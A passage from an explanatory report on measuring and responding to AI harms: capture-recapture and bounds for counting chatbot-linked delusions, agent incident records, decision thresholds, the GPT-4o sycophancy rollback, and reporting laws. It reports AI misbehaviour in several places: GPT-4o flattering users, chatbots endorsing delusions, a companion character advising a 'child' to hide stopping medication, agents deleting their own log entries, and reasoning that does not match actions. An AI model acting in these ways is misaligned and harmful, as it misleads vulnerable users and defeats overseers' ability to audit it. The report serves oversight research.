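Adding a third list allows a more flexible model, but analysts may not be able to tell from the data which model is right. Jones and colleagues used English records of drug treatment, arrests and probation, which together contained 192,551 people with a drug problem. Four models fitted the records perfectly, yet their estimates of the total ranged from 288,000 to 927,000. The model analysts would normally choose gave the highest estimate, which would mean that 2.7% of people aged 15 to 64 used heroin or crack cocaine, a rate experts consider infeasible. Jones and colleagues recommend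 recording who referred each person and when the person entered each list, so that analysts can remove the referrals.

Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, tested the method where the true total was known. He replayed the actions of AI agents while repeatedly shutting down the software that delivered two of their logs. The same outages damaged both logs, and the 95% interval from their overlap contained the true number of actions in only 10 of 277 runs. When he added a different kind of evidence, a record of what the agents had actually changed, a 95% interval contained the true number in 269 of the runs. (He had excluded another 23 for technical faults. Counting those as failures makes it 269 of 300.)

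Even the better method can fail without warning. In a simulation with three logs, Theodoro made the first two lose 20% more of the actions that the third couldn't record. The share of intervals that contained the true value fell from about 95% to 19%, though the intervals were hardly any wider.

For chatbot harms, the most useful second list would therefore come from a source that doesn't depend on publicity, such as coroners or hospitals. Even then, the estimate would leave out people who never told anyone about the chatbot, because they would have almost no chance of appearing on either list. Kumar and colleagues make a similar point about their agent registry, where duplicate reports of known events can't show how many events nobody disclosed.

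Where registers are good, capture-recapture can correct a comparison between groups as well as a count. *Estimating Prevalence of Post-war Health Disorders Using Capture-recapture Data* (2022) examined US military personnel with ALS, a fatal nerve disease. The recorded yearly rates were 0.57 per 100,000 for those who had deployed to the Gulf War and 0.38 for those who had not. Adjusting for missed cases increased the rates to 0.76 and 0.44 and their ratio from 1.5 to about 1.7. The records had missed a larger share of the deployed patients, which made deployment look less risky. A study of chatbot users could overstate or understate the risk if doctors asked some patients about AI more often than others.

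### Stating a range instead of a guess

When researchers can't estimate the reporting probability, they can still calculate the number of cases for an assumed range of probabilities. If a group receives 100 reports a year and between 1% and 10% of cases are reported to it, there are between 1,000 and 10,000 cases a year.

The same approach can put bounds on how common a characteristic is among all cases. ChatGPT appears in 68% of the accounts that Morrin and colleagues analysed. If those accounts were a tenth of all cases, ChatGPT's share of all cases could be anywhere from 7%, if it played no part in the unreported ones, to 97%, if it was involved in all of them. If the accounts were nine-tenths of all cases, the range would be 61% to 71%. Srivastava and Sah suggest applying these bounds, which the economist Charles Manski developed, to AI incident databases.

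Kumar and colleagues used bounds for a different uncertainty, the role the AI agent had played, which was debatable in 113 of their records. They resolved every doubtful record first to make the share of real harm as low as possible, and then to make it as high as possible. This gave a range of 27% to 42%. These bounds don't require anyone to settle the doubtful cases, but they describe only the events in the registry.

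Bounds are often too wide to guide a decision. A range of 7% to 97% is still useful because it shows how much a precise-looking estimate of 68% depends on assuming that reported and unreported cases are alike.

### A worked estimate of yearly cases

The Human Line Project's form can provide a rough estimate of how many people a year develop delusions that they, or someone close to them, link to a chatbot. Some of these people would have fallen ill anyway.

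Between 7 August 2025 and 2 February 2026, the form received 237 responses. Morrin and colleagues could use 185 of them and found delusions in 102. All the other inputs below are assumptions:

| Input | Low | Middle | High | Yearly cases if only this input varies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports of delusions a year (assumed) | 102 | 150 | 207 | 8,200 to 16,600 |
| Share that are real, separate cases (assumed) | 60% | 80% | 100% | 9,000 to 15,000 |
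| Reporting probability (assumed) | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 1,200 to 120,000 |

The yearly number of reports would be 102 if the form's first six months cleared a full year's backlog, and 207 if reports kept arriving at the same pace. With the middle values:

cases = 150 × 0.8 / 0.01 = 12,000 a year

Using the most extreme values for every input gives a range of about 600 to 207,000. The reporting probability matters far more than any other input, since it alone can change the estimate a hundredfold. Even perfect agreement about which reports describe real delusions would hardly narrow the range.

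A Bayesian estimate can do better by adding outside evidence and treating some values as more plausible than others. Astral Codex Ten's reader survey suggested about 1 case per 10,000 people a year, or 100,000 among an assumed billion users. If we assume a 95% chance that this figure is right to within a factor of ten, and the same for the 1% reporting probability, we would expect about 1,000 genuine reports a year (100,000 × 1%) before looking at the form. The middle values in the table imply 120 (150 × 0.8), about an eighth as many.

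Either there are fewer cases than the reader survey suggested, or a smaller share of them reach the group. The model divides the shortfall according to how uncertain each figure was:

share of the shortfall due to fewer cases = s₁² / (s₁² + s₂²)

Here s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the logarithms of the number of cases and the reporting probability. They are equal in this example, so both estimates are divided by the square root of 8.3, or about 2.9. This gives 35,000 cases a year and a reporting probability of 0.35%. The 95% range is about 7,000 to 180,000 cases, if we treat the two uncertainties as independent bell curves on a logarithmic scale and the 120 reports as exact.

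That range is still wide, and both starting figures are weak. Changing either by a factor of ten would change the result by a factor of about three. But researchers could measure the reporting probability. Suppose psychiatrists identified 800 patients with delusions linked to chatbots and asked whether they or their relatives had contacted the Human Line Project. If eight had, the reporting probability would be 1%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.4% to 2.0%. Using that estimate in the model would give about 14,000 cases a year, with a range of roughly 7,000 to 28,000.

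The Vanderbilt team found 28 patients in more than three years, so finding 800 might take nearly 30 hospital systems of that size over a similar period. People who reach a hospital may be more likely than others to contact a support group, and the true number of cases would then be higher than estimated.

A better model would let the reporting probability vary. Of the 185 accounts, 69% come from North Americans, presumably because people elsewhere are less likely to have heard of a group based in Montreal. An estimate for North America alone would therefore be more reliable than one for the world. Reporting also rises after press coverage. *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026) shows how to model such differences. Its model divides incidents by period or region, records which reporting systems caught each known incident, and estimates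 how many incidents none of them caught. It estimates the deaths in those missing incidents separately, since one incident can kill many people.

None of this shows how many of the cases chatbots caused. If we also assume that chatbots caused between 10% and 90% of 35,000 linked cases, then between 3,500 and 31,500 of them would not otherwise have happened. More reports wouldn't narrow that range, but a matched comparison could.

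### Sources with unrelated biases

Combining sources in one model requires numerical estimates of each source's bias, which often don't exist. Triangulation is a less formal approach that gives more weight to a conclusion when several sources with different biases support it. For example, the support group and the hospital studies have opposite biases on psychiatric history, but both include people with no known earlier psychosis.

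Comparing methods can also show that a conclusion needs narrowing. In *DelusionEval*, GPT-5.4 gave more delusional replies as the researchers added earlier messages from real users' logs. In Nicholls and colleagues' test with an imaginary patient, a longer history made some models riskier but others safer. The methods have different weaknesses, and together their results support the claim that earlier messages affect how a chatbot handles delusions, but not that longer conversations are always more dangerous.

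Sources that look separate may still share a bias. A widely reported case can bring more people to a support group, prompt doctors to ask about chatbots and remind survey respondents of a friend's breakdown. If all three counts rise in the same month, the news coverage may be the cause. A coroner's count of suicides would be less affected, although publicity could still influence whether the coroner looked at the person's chatbot conversations.

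### What a record of an agent incident needs

AI agents leave more evidence than chatbots, because they act on files, accounts and other software. In 2024, for example, an agent with remote access to a user's computer made changes that left the machine unusable. An entry in a public database could record that much. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, set out what investigators would need to explain it:

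| Type of information | What it includes | What it could reveal about the broken computer |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Instructions, material the agent read, its written reasoning, its actions and their times | Whether the user's request was unclear or the agent ignored it |
| System details | Model version, settings, recent changes, the code that connects the model to its tools | Whether a recent update introduced the fault |
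| Tools | Permissions, tool versions, error messages, the state of the machine before and after | Whether the agent had more access than it needed, or never saw a warning |

Public databases usually omit all three because they rely on news stories and voluntary submissions. In the agent registry, Kumar and colleagues had to mark the agent's access to tools as unknown in all 487 records. Without these details, different failures can look identical. Ezell and colleagues cite two crashes of the same self-driving vehicle with similar injuries. One involved unexpected braking and the other a misidentified stop sign, so the two problems need different repairs.

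Records of near misses would help distinguish an unreliable agent from a badly supervised one. Srivastava and Sah imagine a bank whose AI makes 1,000 credit decisions a month and gets 3% of them wrong. If 85% of the errors go through unchecked, about 25 harmful decisions result each month. If human reviewers catch 85% of the errors, four or five do. A database that listed only the harmful decisions would make the AI look more than five times as error-prone in the first case as in the second, though it makes 30 errors a month in both.

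Investigators can't assume that a log is complete. Theodoro notes that the usual security methods can prove that nobody altered an entry, but not that every action was recorded. Agents have deleted entries from their own logs, sometimes without being told to. An agent's written reasoning is useful evidence of what went wrong, but Ezell and colleagues caution that it doesn't always match the process that produced the action. Investigators can check both the log and the reasoning against a record from outside the agent, such as a bank's list of transactions.

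### Privacy and independent access

Most of these methods need conversations that people never meant to publish. Removing names isn't always enough to protect these people, because dozens of small details in a long log can together identify someone. For *DelusionEval*, eight researchers checked the 20-message excerpts by hand before releasing them. The team didn't release the longer versions because it couldn't reliably anonymise them, so outsiders can't fully check the finding that longer histories make some behaviours worse.

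Secure access would avoid some of the conflict between protecting privacy and linking records. Researchers could analyse full logs inside a protected system and take out only the results. An intermediary could also match consenting users' chats to their hospital records and give researchers the linked data with code numbers in place of names. Researchers could then recognise duplicates and trace referrals without being told who anyone was.

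The logs may no longer exist by the time someone asks for them. When Ezell and colleagues wrote in 2025, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it had detected a rule violation. Some business customers had agreements under which AI companies stored nothing. In the Human Line Project accounts that gave a duration, symptoms lasted a median of four months, so a family might easily report a harm after the company had deleted its copy. Ezell and colleagues propose keeping complete logs for an initial period, and keeping them longer when an incident needs investigation or an agent does risky work, such as handling a user's money. Longer storage means more private material could leak.

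Companies have little incentive to share findings that could be used against them in court, and Ezell and colleagues add that unclear liability rules discourage companies from documenting incidents at all. A regulator can demand the records, but it may lack the expertise to analyse them, and the public may never see its conclusions. Ezell and colleagues' proposed remedies include redacted incident reports, fuller logs for investigators on request, and regular public summaries of trends. They also want investigators of serious incidents to have secure access to the version of the model involved, to try to reproduce the failure.

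Moore and colleagues recommend secure repositories where independent researchers and health authorities could study anonymised cases, and want companies to publish their safety experiments whatever the results. If a company deposited only the conversations its own detector had flagged, researchers could measure the detector's precision but not its recall, and they would have no ordinary users for comparison. To fill both gaps, they would also need a random sample of all conversations, preferably one they had drawn themselves.

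## How strong the evidence must be before acting

Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance that chatbots raise the rate of psychosis shouldn't state this as fact. They may still have good reason to support a warning, because whether a measure is worthwhile depends on its benefits and drawbacks as well as on the evidence.

Let p be the probability that the harm is real, C the cost of a measure, and B the harm it would avert if the harm is real. On average, the measure does more good than harm if p × B is greater than C, so the rule is:

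act if p > C / B

A measure that costs $1 million and would prevent $50 million in harm is worth taking if there is more than a 2% chance that the harm is real. If the measure costs $40 million, the chance must be above 80%. The same calculation works for lives or any other unit, provided that both sides use the same one.

B covers only the harm that the measure would prevent, which may be a small part of the total. "Real" has to mean that the AI causes the harm, since changing a chatbot does not help people who would have fallen ill anyway. Self-selected reports are weakest as evidence of causation.

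The threshold for acting also determines how strong new evidence has to be. Someone who starts with a probability of 1% needs a likelihood ratio of about 2 to reach 2%, and about 400 to reach 80%. The mere existence of a report of psychosis during chatbot use can at most double the odds that chatbots double the rate of psychosis, which would leave that person just short of 2%.

### A ladder of responses

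These invented figures show how the rule applies to five possible responses to the same suspected harm:

| Step | Cost | Harm averted if the harm is real | Probability needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigate | 0.24 | 24 | 1% |
| Warn users | 0.25 | 5 | 5% |
| Change a default setting | 6 | 30 | 20% |
| Withdraw the model | 40 | 50 | 80% |
| Restrict all chatbots by law | 180 | 200 | 90% |

An investigation averts no harm by itself, so its 24 is the net gain from changing the default (30 − 6) if a study correctly finds that the harm is real. A perfect study would be worth 1.2 if the initial probability that the harm is real is 5%, and 4.8 at 20%, where the decision is most evenly balanced. At 90% it would be worth only 0.6, because the company should change the default anyway. Real studies can also be wrong, and they take time, during which people may be harmed.

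At an 80% probability of harm, withdrawing the model looks worthwhile only if the alternative is to do nothing. Once the company has changed the default, withdrawal averts only 20 more in harm at a cost of 40, so it isn't worthwhile even if the harm is certain. Decision-makers should therefore compare each step with the next cheaper one.

Not all laws need the strongest evidence. A duty to report incidents may impose little burden, so it needs much less evidence than a ban. Steps that a company can reverse also tend to do less harm, although the US pause of Johnson & Johnson's vaccine damaged public confidence, and the damage lasted after officials lifted the pause.

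### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o on 24 April 2025, when ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable replies. Together with other changes, this seems to have weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check.

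Before OpenAI launched the update, automated tests generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off. None of the launch tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI had to decide whether the testers' impressions alone justified holding the update back. It released the update and later called that decision "the wrong call".

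The favourable user trial was weaker evidence than it looked, because people often enjoy flattery. Suppose users would like 70% of sound updates and 90% of sycophantic ones. A good result would then have a likelihood ratio of 9 to 7 in favour of sycophancy, which would raise a 10% suspicion to 12.5%. If testers feel uneasy about 60% of sycophantic updates and 20% of sound ones, their unease would raise it further, to 30%. Holding an update back for two weeks does little harm, so a 30% chance of sycophancy would probably have been enough to justify the delay.

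Those figures are invented, and OpenAI doesn't say how often its testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out fine. It had released five major updates to GPT-4o in a year. If testers had felt uneasy about every one, their unease about this one would have been little evidence of a problem.

*The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts that users complained after the launch that the model had become fawning. OpenAI spent two days watching user feedback, usage and internal signals. Late on Sunday it changed the model's hidden instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

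This evidence was enough for that step. Self-selected complaints are good evidence of what a chatbot writes, particularly when OpenAI's staff can type the same messages and read the replies. Nobody had to show that flattery had made anyone ill, because flattery already broke OpenAI's own rules for the model. The previous version was also ready to use, so switching back took little effort. But the bad update was live for less than a week, so withdrawing it could have prevented only a small part of the harms that Human Line Project members date to the spring and summer of 2025.

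OpenAI has since committed to blocking launches on the basis of qualitative signals, even when user trials look good. It also planned an optional early-testing phase. The volunteers would be self-selected too, but they could report problems before the update reached hundreds of millions of people.

### The attorneys general's letter

On 9 December 2025, 42 attorneys general of US states and territories wrote to 13 AI companies about "sycophantic and delusional outputs". They listed five deaths or groups of deaths, along with domestic violence, poisonings, hospital stays for psychosis and other delusional spirals. Their footnotes cite mostly news stories, as well as a court order and the medical report on bromide poisoning. They said many of their offices had received similar complaints, but didn't say how many.

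They also gave ten examples of disturbing conversations with children, which they said "parents have publicly reported". For eight of the ten, the footnotes lead to research by the campaign group ParentsTogether Action, whose adult researchers had posed as children on Character.AI. The researchers logged 669 harmful replies in 50 hours of conversation with 50 characters. One character told a supposed 13-year-old how to hide from her parents that she had stopped taking her antidepressants.

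This is better evidence than a parent's recollection in one respect, because the group published the full transcripts. They show that the characters would write such things to an account registered to a child. However, the researchers wrote the child's side of every conversation, so their average of one harmful reply every five minutes doesn't measure how often real children receive such replies.

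The attorneys general gave the companies until 16 January 2026 to commit to 16 changes, which need very different amounts of evidence to justify them. Testing models for sycophancy before release, logging incidents publicly and publishing complaint statistics are cheap ways to learn more, so documented examples of the behaviour are enough to justify them, even if its rate is unknown. A permanent warning beside the text box would also be cheap, but the attorneys general cite no evidence that it would prevent any harm, and if it wouldn't, it isn't worth adding however likely the harm is.

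The attorneys general also asked companies to recall products if they "cannot stem" dangerous outputs of these kinds. A recall would need evidence about a particular product, which the letter mostly lacks, and a narrower definition of "delusional" output. The letter applies that term to any output that is false or likely to mislead, and every chatbot sometimes gets a fact wrong. It also gives no rate to support its claim that the harm "continues to grow". The letter justified asking questions and demanding tests, but not withdrawing products.

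### Character.AI and minors

In October 2025, Character.AI went much further and announced that it would stop users under 18 from having open-ended chats with its characters by 25 November. Fortune (2025) reported that until then these chats would be limited to two hours a day at first, and then to less. According to BBC's *Character.ai to ban teens from talking to its AI chatbots*, the company said it was responding to "reports and feedback from regulators, safety experts, and parents". SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that the company also cited "recent news reports raising questions", and that the change affects about 10% of its 20 million users.

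None of these reasons is a measurement, though Character.AI stored its users' conversations and could have estimated how often those with teenagers went wrong and whether a narrower restriction would have worked. It also faced lawsuits, including one over the death of a 14-year-old in Florida. A company being sued weighs its legal risk as well as the harm to users, so the restriction could make sense for Character.AI on evidence too weak to justify it for society as a whole.

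Losing access also carried a risk. In KQED's *AI Safety Expert Warns Parents to Watch Kids*, a bioethics professor at the University of California, Berkeley warned that teenagers who detached too quickly from an AI companion might be vulnerable to self-harm or suicide. Suppose the ban caused a crisis for one in 10,000 of two million minors, or 200 in total. If there was a 50% chance that open-ended chats were harmful, the ban would be worthwhile only if it would prevent more than 400 similar crises in the case where they were harmful. Reducing hours gradually was a sensible way to lower the risk. If the company had also restricted access for some randomly chosen teenagers a few weeks before the others, it could have learned whether the change helped them.

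The reports were enough to justify urgent restrictions on sexual and dangerous content for minors. It is less clear whether they justified ending all open-ended chat, because that depends on how well narrower safeguards would have worked and how much teenagers gained from harmless conversations.

The restriction may not last. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, and Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) describes the states' concern that the limits were voluntary and incomplete, and that a buyer could reverse them. In California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (2026), 42 attorneys general opposed a sale that would include the private chats of more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. The company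 chose a winning bidder at the start of December, but The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) notes that a court hearing was still to come. The chats may be among the best evidence of how companion chatbots affect teenagers, but they are also records that teenagers would especially not want sold to a stranger.

### Acting early or waiting

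The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term "evidence dilemma" for the general problem that AI changes quickly while evidence about its risks arrives slowly. Policymakers who wait for more evidence may leave people exposed to harm.

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that too high a standard of evidence leads governments to systematically neglect some risks. It points out that industries have used calls for evidence to delay regulation, as in the debates over tobacco around 1965 and fossil fuels around 1985. If companies hold most of the data and regulators may act only on good data, companies can prevent action by not investigating harms.

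But the historical examples are also selected. Tobacco and fossil fuels come to mind because the early alarms were right. Parents who acted on the false alarm over the MMR vaccine left their children unprotected against measles. A fair test of acting early would include false alarms, most of which people have probably forgotten.

Casper and colleagues' main recommendation, which doesn't depend on those examples, is that regulators begin by making it easier to identify, study and debate AI risks. They list 15 goals for doing so, and a small probability of harm is enough to justify most of them. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) similarly argues that public bodies should neither dismiss harms because the data are incomplete nor overstate how certain they are.

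Besides his argument about base rates, Masley objects that protecting everyone from delusions would make chatbots too restrictive for people like him to enjoy. He wants to be free to have a chatbot play God. He compares such protection to YouTube banning a video that repeatedly tells viewers they are gods, which he and his friends watch as a joke. He thinks delusional people need therapy, medication and help avoiding products that might harm them.

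Small burdens add up across a billion users. Suppose a safeguard wastes one minute of each user's time a year, or about 1,900 years in total. If chatbots are the cause, it would prevent 10,000 two-month psychotic episodes, or about 1,700 years of psychosis. If a minute of irritation were as bad as a minute of psychosis, the safeguard wouldn't be worthwhile even if we were certain of the cause. If psychosis is ten times as bad, the safeguard is worthwhile when the probability that chatbots are the cause is above about 11%. Most people would surely put the multiple much higher than ten, which would lower that threshold further.

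The strength of evidence needed also depends on how many users the safeguard affects. A safeguard that affected only 1% of users would lower the threshold a hundredfold, to about 0.1%. Masley assumes that protection requires restricting everyone, but in tests with an imaginary delusional patient, some widely available models resisted the delusions far better than others. Those tests didn't check whether the safer models would still play the role of God for someone who was plainly joking.

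Reports of harm also leave out the people whom chatbots help, such as someone ChatGPT talked through a bad night. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that about 8% of the relevant conversations about suicide and self-harm were going badly by late 2025. Making a chatbot end every such conversation would prevent the bad 8% but also lose the other 92%. That would be an improvement only if each bad conversation did more than 11.5 times as much harm as each of the others did good. That is possible when a life may be at stake, but a collection of bad conversations can't show whether it is true. Improving the bad replies avoids most of this trade-off, so it requires much less evidence than ending the conversations.

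Arguments for waiting are weakest when nobody is using the time to learn anything. It can be wise to postpone a ban until a matched comparison of users is finished, but postponing it indefinitely because no such comparison exists means accepting any harm that is occurring.

### What happens when reports carry weight

If regulators start to act on reports, people will change how they report. Suppose a collector receives 100 accounts, of which 95 are accurate. A large legal settlement then makes the news, and the next 300 accounts include 200 accurate ones and 100 that are mistaken or exaggerated. The collector now hears from more than twice as many real victims, but the chance that a new account is accurate has fallen from 95% to about 67%. Most of the extra errors needn't be lies, since people may sincerely come to blame AI for an old breakdown after seeing a lawyer's advertisement.

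Campaigns can also make one source look like several. ParentsTogether Action deliberately looked for harmful replies, and the ones it found reached 42 attorneys general described as reports from parents. Treating the group's study, the press coverage and the attorneys general's letter as three sources would mean counting the same 50 hours of conversation three times.

The attorneys general also want complaint channels with an anonymous option. Anonymity should encourage people who fear ridicule to report, but it makes duplicates harder to spot and follow-up questions harder to ask. An organization collecting reports could keep most of the benefit by taking names in confidence, as NASA does with pilots.

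Suppose two chatbots each harm 1,000 people a year. One company has a prominent complaint button and receives 200 complaints, while the other hides its form and receives 20. If regulators punish the first company for receiving more complaints, it will learn to hide its form too. Regulators would do better to penalise companies for concealing harms than for recording them.

Voluntary disclosure is already rare. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compared 9,001 AI incidents with what the companies involved had told the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which requires companies to describe risks that matter to investors. Companies reported fewer than 2% of the incidents themselves. Among 1,901 incidents with company filings both before and after, half were of a type the company never disclosed as a risk.

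How much companies disclosed depended on who bore the harm. Their filings covered the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, which tend to hurt the company itself, but for only 2% of harms to society, such as damage to the information people rely on. Even the 67% overstates disclosure, because a general sentence about the company's AI could count.

Requiring companies to disclose risks can also produce statements that tell readers little. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research that found companies' stated cybersecurity risks used to be associated with later breaches. The link weakened after SEC guidance in 2011 led companies to disclose such risks whether or not they were especially exposed. Something similar may be happening with AI, which 12% of S&P 500 companies named as a material risk in 2023 and 72% in 2025. Disclosure worked better for US mines, where injuries fell after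 operators had to include their safety records in financial filings, perhaps because an injury count is harder to pad with vague language than a list of possible risks.

### What the reporting laws would reveal

Laws can make companies report harms whether or not it suits them. Mengesha and colleagues summarise the main duties in the European Union, California and New York:

| Law | Who must report | What they must report |
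|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Companies that provide or deploy "high-risk" systems | Serious incidents, to national authorities |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Companies that provide general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Serious incidents, to the EU's AI Office |
| California, SB 53 | A handful of frontier developers | Catastrophic-scale harm, security breaches and loss of control |
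| New York, RAISE Act | A handful of frontier developers | Catastrophic-scale harm, security breaches and loss of control |

California's law has been in force since January 2026 and gives developers 15 days to report. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report, and covers those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026).

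Suppose a man spends a month in hospital after a chatbot has endorsed his delusions for weeks. The harm would be far smaller than the kind California and New York target. In the EU it might count as a serious incident, but the company would first have to learn that he was in hospital, and its logs wouldn't show that unless he mentioned it. If he had used a companion app that one company built on another's model, Article 55 would put the duty to report on the model's provider, which may never see the conversation. The app's maker would have to report only if the app itself counted as high-risk.

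The GPT-4o update would probably not have triggered a report under any of these laws. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) finds that the EU and California in most cases require a report only if harm has already happened. When OpenAI withdrew the update, it had evidence that the model flattered users but no evidence that anyone had been injured.

The laws also wouldn't show the public how often incidents happen. They don't require authorities to publish every report, or companies to include a count of how many conversations could have gone wrong. The EU separately requires some companies to monitor their products after release, but Mengesha and colleagues note that it doesn't specify how to analyse the data. Ezell and colleagues found a similar gap in a 2025 draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The draft called for "root cause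 analysis" of incidents, but the EU had not explained how to do one or what information to use.

Regulators could still learn much about the few severe events that the laws cover, including some that companies would otherwise have kept quiet. The public incident logs and complaint statistics that the attorneys general requested would reveal more about psychological harm from chatbots than any of these laws, if companies agreed to publish them. The logs and statistics would be more useful if companies also published the number of conversations and let outsiders check a random sample.

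### Harms that have not happened yet

Reports can't provide evidence about the frequency of a disaster that has never occurred. Suppose a certain kind of AI catastrophe would be impossible to miss, and three years pass without one. A constant yearly probability of up to 63% would still be compatible with that record at the usual 95% confidence level. The risk is also unlikely to stay constant, because the fourth year's models will be able to do things that earlier ones couldn't.

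For such harms, the probability in the threshold rule must come from other evidence, such as tests of what models can do, near misses and arguments about how a disaster might unfold. The required probability can be very low. A measure that costs 1,000 and would avert a harm of 1,000,000 is worth taking if the harm has at least a 0.1% chance of occurring. The rule is therefore easy to abuse, because anyone can justify almost any measure by imagining a large enough disaster. Advocates of a measure should have to explain how it would prevent the disaster, as well as how bad the disaster would be.

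A developer might see its model help someone with a biological weapon and never find out what that person did next. *Designing escalation criteria* proposes that companies should report before any harm is known when there is little time to intervene, when severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and when no single organisation can see both the danger and its results. The requirement that harm be likely seems too strict for a mere notification. If telling a regulator could avert a harm 10,000 times greater than the burden of telling them, a 0.01% chance of averting it is enough to justify doing so.

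Public health already has a rule of this kind. The World Health Organization's International Health Regulations require countries to notify the organisation of even a single case of smallpox.
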